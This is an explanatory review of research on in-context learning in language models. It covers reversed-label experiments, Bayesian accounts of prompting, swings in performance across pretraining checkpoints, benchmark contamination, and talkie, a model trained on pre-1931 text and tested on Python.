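In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels on the prompt examples in six two-way classification tasks, with 16 examples of each class. The change had little effect on small models, whose accuracy against the original labels hardly fell. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to about chance. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was following the reversed labels most of the time.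 Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override what pretraining taught emerges as models get larger.

The researchers' evidence that model size matters is weaker than it looks. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002, and they classed the largest GPT-3 model as "small" because it behaved like the small ones. Google's PaLM models allow a cleaner comparison because all three sizes had the same training data. With reversed labels, the lowest score among them was 31%.

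Instruction tuning made the PaLM models less likely to follow reversed labels. The tuned versions never scored clearly below chance, even when every label was wrong, but they did better than the base models when the labels were the meaningless words "foo" and "bar". Wei and colleagues infer that tuning helps a model learn from the pairs but increases its reliance on the ordinary meanings of words even more. This effect may depend on the kind of tuning, since text-davinci-002 belonged to a family that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions.

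Later tests of small models gave mixed results. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using up to eight demonstrations. These are the percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task | Accuracy, no demonstrations | Accuracy, eight ordinary | Accuracy, eight reversed | Answers that follow the reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
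| Film reviews (two labels) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| Whether two questions mean the same (two labels) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 28.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (three labels) | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 27.0 |
| News topics (four labels) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 20.8 |

The second row clearly shows task recognition. Every demonstration had the wrong label, yet the model did the original task far better with the demonstrations than without them. On film reviews, the model followed the prompt about half the time. On news topics, the demonstrations confused the model more than they taught it, since about a third of its answers matched neither the true label nor the reversed one.

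Krishna Kumar concludes that few-shot prompts cannot make models of this size redefine a label. The main evidence is an "override rate" of exactly zero, but the rate has to be zero because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its reversal. The accuracy figures support a weaker conclusion. On the sentiment tasks, one reversed demonstration lowered accuracy on the true labels by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the model was moving towards the new labels at eight demonstrations, the most it was given.

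Other small models have gone further. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested learned reversed labels on some tasks, including three with 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights whose designs replace some or all of the Transformer's attention. More demonstrations helped, and models based on attention gained the most. But in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse on reversed labels than on ordinary ones, even with as many demonstrations as the researchers could use.

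*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task in which a model decides whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. When the researchers swapped the answers "yes" and "no", prompting alone did very badly, while training the model further on the examples did much better.

### The Bayesian account

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers a theory of how a model could weigh the demonstrations against pretraining. A document usually keeps to one kind of content. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such a document well, a model has to work out early what kind of text it is reading. Xie and colleagues argue that it does the same with a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian",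 it infers that the text pairs names with nationalities, so it continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

On this account the model's prediction is an average over all the tasks it knows, weighted by how probable each task is given the prompt:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ over tasks of p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The weights come from Bayes' rule:

p(task | prompt) is proportional to p(task) × p(prompt | task)

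Here p(task) is the prior, which reflects how common the task was in the training data, and p(prompt | task) measures how well the task explains the demonstrations. (Xie and colleagues write an integral instead of a sum and call the tasks "concepts".)

As an invented example, suppose a model assigns prior odds of 999 to 1 in favour of ordinary labels over reversed ones, and a 5% chance that any label is a mistake in either case. A great movie labelled "negative" then has a probability of 0.95 if the labels are reversed and 0.05 if they are ordinary, so each such demonstration is 19 times as likely under reversed labels. After n such demonstrations, the odds in favour of reversed labels are 19ⁿ to 999.

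| Reversed demonstrations | Odds on the reversed task | Probability of the reversed task | Probability of labelling new praise "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1 | 19 to 999 | 2% | 7% |
| 2 | 361 to 999 | 27% | 29% |
| 3 | 6,859 to 999 | 87% | 84% |
| 4 | 130,321 to 999 | 99% | 94% |

The last column averages the two tasks' predictions, as in the formula. After three demonstrations, for example, it is 0.87 × 0.95 + 0.13 × 0.05, or about 0.84. The model's prediction barely changes after the first demonstration, then reverses almost completely over the next two. Models that have seen only a few reversed labels may therefore seem unable to learn them.

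Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the prediction becomes as good as possible even though prompts don't look like ordinary documents. For example, a prompt may go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", which no biography does. The proof assumes that each example provides more information about the task than the unusual format removes. They also trained small networks on artificial documents, each generated from a hidden concept. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and experiments with altered data showed that this ability depended on the hidden concepts.

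The proof also assumes that the task in the prompt is among those the model learned in pretraining. If the prior for reversed labels were zero, no number of demonstrations could raise it, because zero multiplied by 19 any number of times is still zero. The theory in its original form therefore describes only task recognition.

### Where real models depart from it

Demonstrations add up more slowly in real models than in the example. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a modified formula to the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

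log odds after N demonstrations = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting point, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is the discount. In plain Bayesian updating, α = 0, so every demonstration counts equally. With α = 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, and the model in the invented example would need nine demonstrations instead of three to reach 87%.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of questions in which the demonstrations gave the model an unusual personality, and on financial news with its three sentiment labels reassigned. They found the gradual start and sudden rise that the theory predicts, and on the personality questions the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data not used for fitting. However, they fitted the formula to averages over many prompts and chose its constants to match the data. The good fit shows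 that the model's average behaviour follows a Bayesian curve, but not that the network performs a Bayesian calculation.

Language models' individual predictions break one of the rules of Bayesian learning. If the order of the observations carries no information, as with patients in a drug trial, it should not affect the prediction. A model that has seen 50 patients should therefore predict the same for the 100th as for the 51st, on average, even if it first makes up the patients in between. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, using Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data. The rule held when the models generated a few extra observations, but their predictions drifted when they generated many. Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from a prompt is not Bayesian.

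Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that result but argue that the error is small. They compared two Qwen2.5 models with an exact Bayesian predictor on random sequences of zeros and ones. After 256 symbols, the 7-billion-weight model was worse by 0.020 bits per prediction and the 14-billion-weight model by 0.011. For comparison, the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models shown flips of a biased coin also updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the models' errors came from poor starting assumptions about the coin.

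Order may matter more in a set of labelled reviews than in a sequence of coin tosses, which is much simpler. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of scientific evidence at different points among nine neutral ones. In four models, it changed the stated belief more when it came first. The Bayesian formula is therefore a good approximation to how models learn from simple data, but a less reliable guide to how they respond to any single prompt.

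### How one model changes during pretraining

These studies mostly tested finished models, but Wen, Wu and colleagues followed models through pretraining in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (September 2026). They used OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion weights, and repeated the tests on Apertus with 8 and 70 billion. The developers of both model families have released their training data and many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

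Each of their six tests offers a tempting wrong answer, or requires the model to connect scattered facts.

| Test | What the prompt contains | Tempting answer | Answer scored as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed labels | Praise labelled "negative" and complaints labelled "positive" | "Positive" for a new piece of praise | "Negative" |
| Repeated answer | Algebra problems that all have the answer 83 | 83 | 16 |
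| Rising answers | Sums with the answers 1, 2, 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Plausible claims | Obvious truths and falsehoods, then the claim that a day on Mercury is longer than its year | False | True |
| Trick questions | No demonstrations; a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more | $0.10 for the ball | $0.05 |
| Hidden identity | About 90 to 100 facts about an unnamed person, such as Hitler's alias "Wolf" | None set in advance | The name of his doctor |

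In all but the last test, Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so a badly formatted reply could not count as a mistake. They averaged results over four random choices of demonstrations.

The models switched back and forth between the two kinds of answer, often abruptly. In the most striking case, a version of the rising-answers test with 32 demonstrations, OLMo 3 with 32 billion weights scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. These checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart, about 1% of the text the model had seen by then. Its scores stayed level throughout on ten ordinary benchmarks, including sentiment with the usual labels, mathematics problems and general knowledge.

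When the labels were reversed, models also switched between checkpoints on eight datasets, with 24 to 100 demonstrations. Some checkpoints followed the prompt, while others kept to the labels' ordinary meanings. On long film reviews, the smaller models consistently kept to the ordinary meanings, while the larger ones often followed the prompt. In the hidden-identity test, the 32-billion-parameter model named Hitler about 90% of the time from two trillion training tokens onwards. But its accuracy on questions that needed a further step, such as naming his doctor, varied between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

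Wen and colleagues count following the prompt as generalisation in the reversed-label test, but in the rising-answers test the model fails by following a pattern in the prompt instead of using the arithmetic it learned in pretraining. The swing from 81% to 0% is therefore not a case of pretraining overriding the demonstrations.

The Bayesian account may explain how a small change in the weights could have such a large effect. All 32 demonstrations fit both "do the subtraction" and "add one to the last answer" (counting). Suppose the model assigns each demonstration 1.2 times as much probability under subtraction as under counting. Together, the 32 demonstrations then favour subtraction by about 340 to 1. If a little more training reverses the ratio, they favour counting by the same odds. The figure of 1.2 is invented, and the effect would be smaller in practice because later demonstrations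 count for less, so this is only a conjecture.

### Explaining the swings

Wen and colleagues tested several simpler explanations.

- **Noisy tests.** The level scores on ordinary benchmarks count against this.
- **All-or-nothing scoring.** A small change in probability can turn a right answer into a wrong one. But the swings also appeared when the researchers measured the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers.
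- **Too little training.** The models had between 9 and 90 times as much text as a widely used rule recommends for their size.
- **Changes in the training text.** The developers had shuffled the data, and the study left out later stages that use a different mixture.
- **Jitter in the weights.** One more training update hardly changed the answers, even with an unusually large step. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

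The test for jitter is the least conclusive, because neighbouring checkpoints are many updates apart. It shows that no single update causes a swing, but it doesn't rule out a gradual drift over thousands of updates.

Wen and colleagues' explanation is that a network has limited capacity, so the shallow patterns it learns early in training, such as repeating the last answer, compete for space with the more general methods it learns later. Which one the model uses at a given moment may depend on the text it has just seen. To test this last idea, they continued training a 32-billion-weight checkpoint on three selections of pretraining data. With randomly chosen text, the rising-answers score kept swinging. It settled at the general answer with text that had favoured general answers during the original training run, and at the shallow answer with text that had favoured the shallow pattern.

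This is good evidence that the data can steer the outcome, but the experiment used only one test. It also did not vary the model's capacity, so it remains a hypothesis that competition for capacity causes the swings. That hypothesis fits the earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining. They also found that adaptively combining two small models could outperform a single model with more than twice as many weights.

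Larger models generalised more often and more consistently across datasets, but had the same swings on harder tasks. Their advantage disappeared when Wen and colleagues compared models trained with equal computation instead of equal amounts of text. A larger model needs more computation for every token, so at equal computation it has trained on less text. In the 2023 study of reversed labels, the PaLM models had all trained on the same data, so the largest had used far more computation. The difference that Wei and colleagues attributed to size may partly be due to that extra computation.

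The swings seem to matter beyond these small tests. The researchers chose a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on the tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly, and gave both the same further training in mathematics. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%.

### Meanings that a model registers but cannot use

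A model could fail on reversed labels because it does not represent that "negative" now means praise, or because it represents this but cannot use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (February 2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues found the second kind of failure in a different task.

Researchers placed common, unrelated words at random on an invisible grid and gave the model a long sequence of words made by stepping repeatedly from one position to a neighbouring one. The model could not have learned from its training data that "city" is next to "wing", so it had to work out the layout from the sequence. In three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2, all open models, the representations of neighbouring words moved closer together as the sequence grew, until their arrangement roughly matched the grid.

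The models could use this layout only in narrow circumstances. When they continued the sequence directly, they reliably chose a valid next word. When the same sequence was in the user's message and they had to answer in a reply, they often failed, even though the internal layout was just as accurate. The two cases differed only by a few tokens of formatting between the sequence and the answer.

In a harder test, the prompt gave the sequence, then up to ten demonstrations of a rule such as "go two places down the grid", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The open models' best score was about 40%, on a four-by-four grid. For one-step rules on that grid, picking a neighbour seen in the sequence would score about 33%. When the researchers stated each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models scored over 75%, so those models could learn the rule itself. Representations of the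 words had become less accurate by the time the models reached the demonstrations, which suggests that the layout did not carry over from the sequence to the demonstrations.

Leading commercial models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the coordinates were written out, the two Gemini models tested this way were almost always right. PaLM had likewise scored well above chance at using definitions of invented words given in its prompt. Models seem to use a meaning better when the prompt states it than when they have to infer it.

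### Recognition or learning

Reversing the labels changes only which label goes with which review. A model that relied purely on task recognition, as Pan and colleagues define it, would still label praise positive. Text-davinci-002 and many of the OLMo 3 checkpoints did not, so these models were using the pairings in the prompt.

Even so, the mapping is not wholly new. As with Pan and colleagues' digits, the model can still use a distinction it learned in pretraining, here between praise and complaint. It then only has to swap two words, and swapping may be familiar too, since people write sarcastically and set exercises on opposites. On the Bayesian account, the model could be recognising a rare task, and the experiments cannot distinguish this from building a new task out of familiar parts. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which studied small networks, suggests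 that Bayesian prediction can cover both. Its networks moved between predicting from only the tasks they had already seen and predicting from the wider family those tasks came from.

The word grids come closer to a task that pretraining could not have taught, because the researchers placed the words at random. The models learned something from the prompt but used it poorly. So the evidence for learning from demonstrations is stronger when the task reuses distinctions the model already has than when the model must build the structure itself and then apply it.

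How much a model learns from its demonstrations also depends on when training stops. Scores on reversed labels swung between checkpoints, and the swings on one dataset did little to predict those on another. Across checkpoints, scores on two sets of film reviews correlated at only 0.43, and scores on sentiment classification were almost unrelated to scores on sorting Yahoo questions by topic. A study that tests one finished model on a few datasets, as most of these did, may therefore attribute a result to the model's size or design when another checkpoint of the same model would have reversed it.

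## A model trained on text from before 1931, shown Python

A test score is evidence of generalisation only if the test questions, and close copies of them, were absent from the training data. This is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the web. Brown and colleagues tried to ensure this for GPT-3 but did not fully succeed.

### GPT-3's contamination check

Before training GPT-3, OpenAI searched the training data for runs of 13 words that also occurred in its benchmarks, and deleted each match along with the 200 characters around it. A bug made this filter fail on long documents such as books. Training the model again would have cost too much, so OpenAI tried to measure how much the remaining overlap affected the scores. It flagged every test question that shared a run of up to 13 words with a training document, then compared GPT-3's score on each full benchmark with its score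 on the unflagged questions.

| Benchmark | Unflagged questions | Score, all questions | Score, unflagged only |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC (questions about a passage) | 1% | 44.3 | 54.1 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 7% | 36.5 | 29.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 57% | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 71% | 82.3 | 79.3 |
| German-to-English translation | 75% | 43.0 | 40.8 |
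| TriviaQA (trivia) | 83% | 71.2 | 71.3 |

The check flagged more than half of the questions on a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed. Many of the matches were harmless. For QuAC and DROP, every match the researchers inspected was just the passage the question is about, which the prompt contains anyway, without the question and its answer. Brown and colleagues concluded that either their check had overcounted or contamination had little effect.

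The check could not separate the effect of memorisation from differences in difficulty, because the unflagged questions may be easier or harder than the rest. Scores on the two reading tests moved in opposite directions. On PIQA, the score of a model 25 times smaller than GPT-3 dropped about as much as GPT-3's did when only unflagged questions were counted. The smaller model can memorise far less, so the flagged questions were probably easier. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that easier unflagged questions could also hide a real effect of memorisation.

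Searching for matching words also misses test questions that have been restated. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for training passages that would teach a model to solve a test question without repeating its wording. For example, the Python benchmark MBPP asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data of the open model OLMo 3 contain a function that does this by a different method and with different names. The researchers collected many such pairs, using embeddings to find candidates and a language model to judge them. GPT-3's 13-word rule caught 0.10% of the pairs for MBPP and 6.09% for CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems.

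The same study casts doubt on comparing flagged questions with unflagged ones. The researchers trained OLMo 3 further on copies or close equivalents of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other half. If contamination works like that, it raises scores on flagged and unflagged questions together, so comparing them would not reveal it. However, this was training added afterwards, with a high dose of the test material. At the dose the researchers estimate for real training data, accuracy on the unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points, and results differed on other benchmarks.

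### talkie and its twin

Developers can avoid most of this by training a model on text that is older than the test. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the date because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. Talkie is close to the second-largest version of GPT-3, which also had 13 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

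For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of computing, but on text from FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages.

Python dates from 1991, and talkie's training text should contain neither it nor any other programming language. Prompting talkie with a few Python programs therefore comes close to the end of Brown and colleagues' spectrum where a model has to learn a skill from nothing. As in the Kalamang tests, the prompt has to supply the language, but here a computer can check the answer exactly.

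### The Python test

Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. According to *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026), each problem gives the opening line of a function and an English description of what it should do, and the model's answer has to pass hidden tests. The prompt also contained several randomly chosen Python functions as demonstrations. The researchers tested pairs of models at increasing scale, one trained on old text and the other on the web, and gave each model 100 attempts at every problem.

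The models trained on old text did far worse than the web models, whose training data include code. The old-text models improved slowly but steadily with more training computation. The scale of the results chart ends at 25%, which suggests that even the web models solved no more than about a quarter of the problems.

Every correct program from the old-text models was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt. The most interesting case is a cipher. The problem supplies a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and asks for the function that decodes it. talkie copied the encoding function and changed one character. The essential part of each function is:

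```
encode:  ((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a")
decode:  ((ord(ch) - 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a")
```

Python's `ord` gives the number that a computer uses for a character. Subtracting the number for "a" puts the letters on a scale from 0 for "a" to 25 for "z". `%` gives the remainder after division, so `% 26` sends anything past "z" back to the start of the alphabet. The last step converts the result back to a character's number. To encode "w", which is 22, the program adds 5 to get 27, which leaves a remainder of 1, or "b". To decode "b", it subtracts 5 from 1 to get −4, for which Python gives a remainder of 22, or "w".

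Levine and colleagues say that this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Some understanding is plausible, because the description includes the words "decoded string" and a model trained on old books could know that decoding undoes encoding and that subtraction undoes addition. But the model was also lucky at least once, because in some other programming languages, including C, the remainder of −4 is −4 and the same edit would give the wrong letter. The encoding function doesn't show how Python treats negative numbers, because encoding lower-case letters never produces one.

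### What a hundred attempts can hide

The measure in this test is pass@100, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 100 attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
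| 1% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 99.4% |

A model with a 1% chance of solving each problem on any one try would thus score about 63%, although a user who asked for one program would almost always get a wrong one. The measure is useful for very weak models because it can show slow improvement where scores from a single attempt would all be zero. But a model can raise its score by varying its answers as well as by knowing more, because only one answer has to pass the hidden tests.

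The cipher's formula contains three plus or minus signs, and reversing the first one gives the right answer. Suppose a model only copied the encoding function, and in one attempt out of 20 reversed one of the three signs at random. Each attempt would have a 1/60 chance of success, so 100 attempts would have about an 81% chance of including a correct program, even if the model did not understand inverses. Comparing how often talkie reversed the first sign with how often it reversed each of the other two would distinguish chance from an understanding of inverses, but Levine and colleagues do not report those counts.

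The researchers are cautious about the result and say that the ability has a long way to go before it is notable. Still, the model has to learn something from the prompt to write a correct one-line program, because it can have picked up how to write valid Python only from the demonstrations and the problem. It also has to connect the code to an English description. This is easier with Python than with Kalamang, because Python borrows English words such as "return" and "for" and much of the notation of school algebra, which a reader in 1930 would have recognised.

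### Learning to program by further training

A second experiment trained the models on code instead of only showing them some. On the model page *talkie-web-coder*, the developer ricdomolm reports training talkie and its twin further on the same 100,000 records of attempts to fix software bugs, then testing both on 446 real bugs. The twin fixed 5.75% of them, averaged over three runs, and talkie fixed 4.48%, averaged over five.

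The difference is about six faults, and the twin's own runs ranged from 23 to 31. So the web model's advantage had nearly disappeared, perhaps because training on so much code made its earlier exposure to programming less important. The scores are also so low that the test may be too hard to distinguish two models of this size. Either way, at least part of what talkie lacked in the few-shot test was practice with code, which a handful of demonstrations could not replace.

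### Language, numbers and knowledge

Levine and colleagues also gave the two models standard benchmarks of language understanding, numeracy and knowledge. talkie did about as well as its twin on the core language and numeracy tasks. It did clearly worse on knowledge, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half of that gap.

This is some of the best evidence that pretraining gives a model a general command of language. One model was trained on text from before 1931 and the other on a sample of the modern web, yet they developed similar skill in English. That skill cannot depend on web exercises, forum posts or copies of the benchmarks, as a sceptic might suspect GPT-3's does. Facts and specialised skills, however, do depend on the particular training text.

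The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Introducing talkie*, asked the chat version of talkie to generate an SVG, a kind of computer image, of a pelican riding a bicycle. talkie answered that someone had generated one in 1860 and described how the bird sat on the saddle. The answer is in good English and takes "SVG" to mean some sort of picture, but it only describes the image, whereas a modern chatbot would write the code for one.

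The twins are not a perfectly controlled pair, because their texts differ in subject and quality as well as date. Software converted all of talkie's training text from printed pages, and it made many mistakes. In one sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City becomes the "Emerald Cit4". In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such scans learned, on average over 63 tests, only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 68%. Better transcription might therefore narrow the gap in knowledge, and perhaps in Python. Scanning software based on language models makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which would defeat the purpose of training only on text from before 1931.

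Some of the twin's lead on the Python test could also come from problems it had already seen. HumanEval has been public since 2021, and earlier researchers found restated versions of its problems in widely used training datasets. Talkie was meant to avoid this overlap between training and test data.

### Text from after the cutoff

Tests by Levine and colleagues show that some later text got into talkie's training data, although they call models like it free of contamination "by construction". A library record may carry the wrong date, or an old book may have a modern introduction. The researchers trained a program to detect such documents by their phrases, but it missed some. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws from 1933 and 1935. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of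 Germany.

If pages about the United Nations got into the training data, a page of program code could have too. The data probably didn't contain much Python, since a model that had seen a lot of it should manage more than one-line programs. A small amount is harder to rule out. Searching the data for common Python phrases would be an easy check, but the developers did not publish the data with the model. Willison quotes Levine as promising to try to share it later, or at least the scripts to reproduce it.

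Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) measured leaks more systematically in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of English dating from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of it from books in Harvard's library. They then asked TypewriterLM, talkie and three smaller models about 1,744 historical events and had another language model mark the answers. The chat version of talkie gave the right year and another correct detail for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and 0.0% of later ones. It gave at least one correct detail for 53.3% of the earlier events and 0.9% of the later ones.

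Those leak rates are low, but the test can miss leaks, because a model that recalls only about a third of the events its training text should cover may also fail to recall most of what leaked. In an earlier run, talkie correctly dated the New Deal to 1933.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to their probable sources. The fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 probably came from a yearly report on American minerals that began in 1882, and an earlier version's information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The library catalogue gives each series the date of its first volume, so the filter let in every later volume.

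### TypewriterLM and the style of the test

TypewriterLM was not tested on programming, so the Python result still rests on talkie and the smaller models trained with it. Luo and colleagues compared several models on ordinary benchmarks. ARC consists of school science questions in an easier and a harder set. HellaSwag asks which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday activity. Luo and colleagues removed the HellaSwag questions about modern life, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 of the rest in 1800s prose. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each base model. Guessing would score about 25%.

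| Model | ARC, easier | ARC, harder | HellaSwag, timeless topics | HellaSwag, old prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (text to 1900) | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM (text to 1913) | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie (text to 1930) | 55.8 | 35.6 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2, largest version | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.4 | 51.6 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Luo and colleagues interpret TypewriterLM's score on the harder ARC questions as evidence of reasoning ability. The score is close to GPT-2's, but both are only about three points better than guessing.

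On HellaSwag, old prose raised the scores of the two models with the earliest cutoffs by about four points and lowered those of the modern models by 7 and 12. talkie trails Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025, by 15 points in modern English and by less than two in the older style. So benchmark scores partly reflect familiarity with a particular kind of English, as well as understanding. This makes it more impressive that talkie matched its twin, since modern tests are likely to favour the twin.

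### Larger models of historical text

Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, and estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. Later accounts of the field don't mention a larger successor to talkie. *Time Machine Experiments* (September 2026) still lists talkie among the largest models of its kind, and two October papers on models trained on older Polish and Chinese texts don't mention a larger one either. One of them, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with four billion weights and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

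It is unknown whether the slow rise in Python scores continues at a larger scale. Luo and colleagues expect leaks of later text into the training data to become a greater problem as these models grow, so anyone reporting a better Python score would also need to search the training data for such text.
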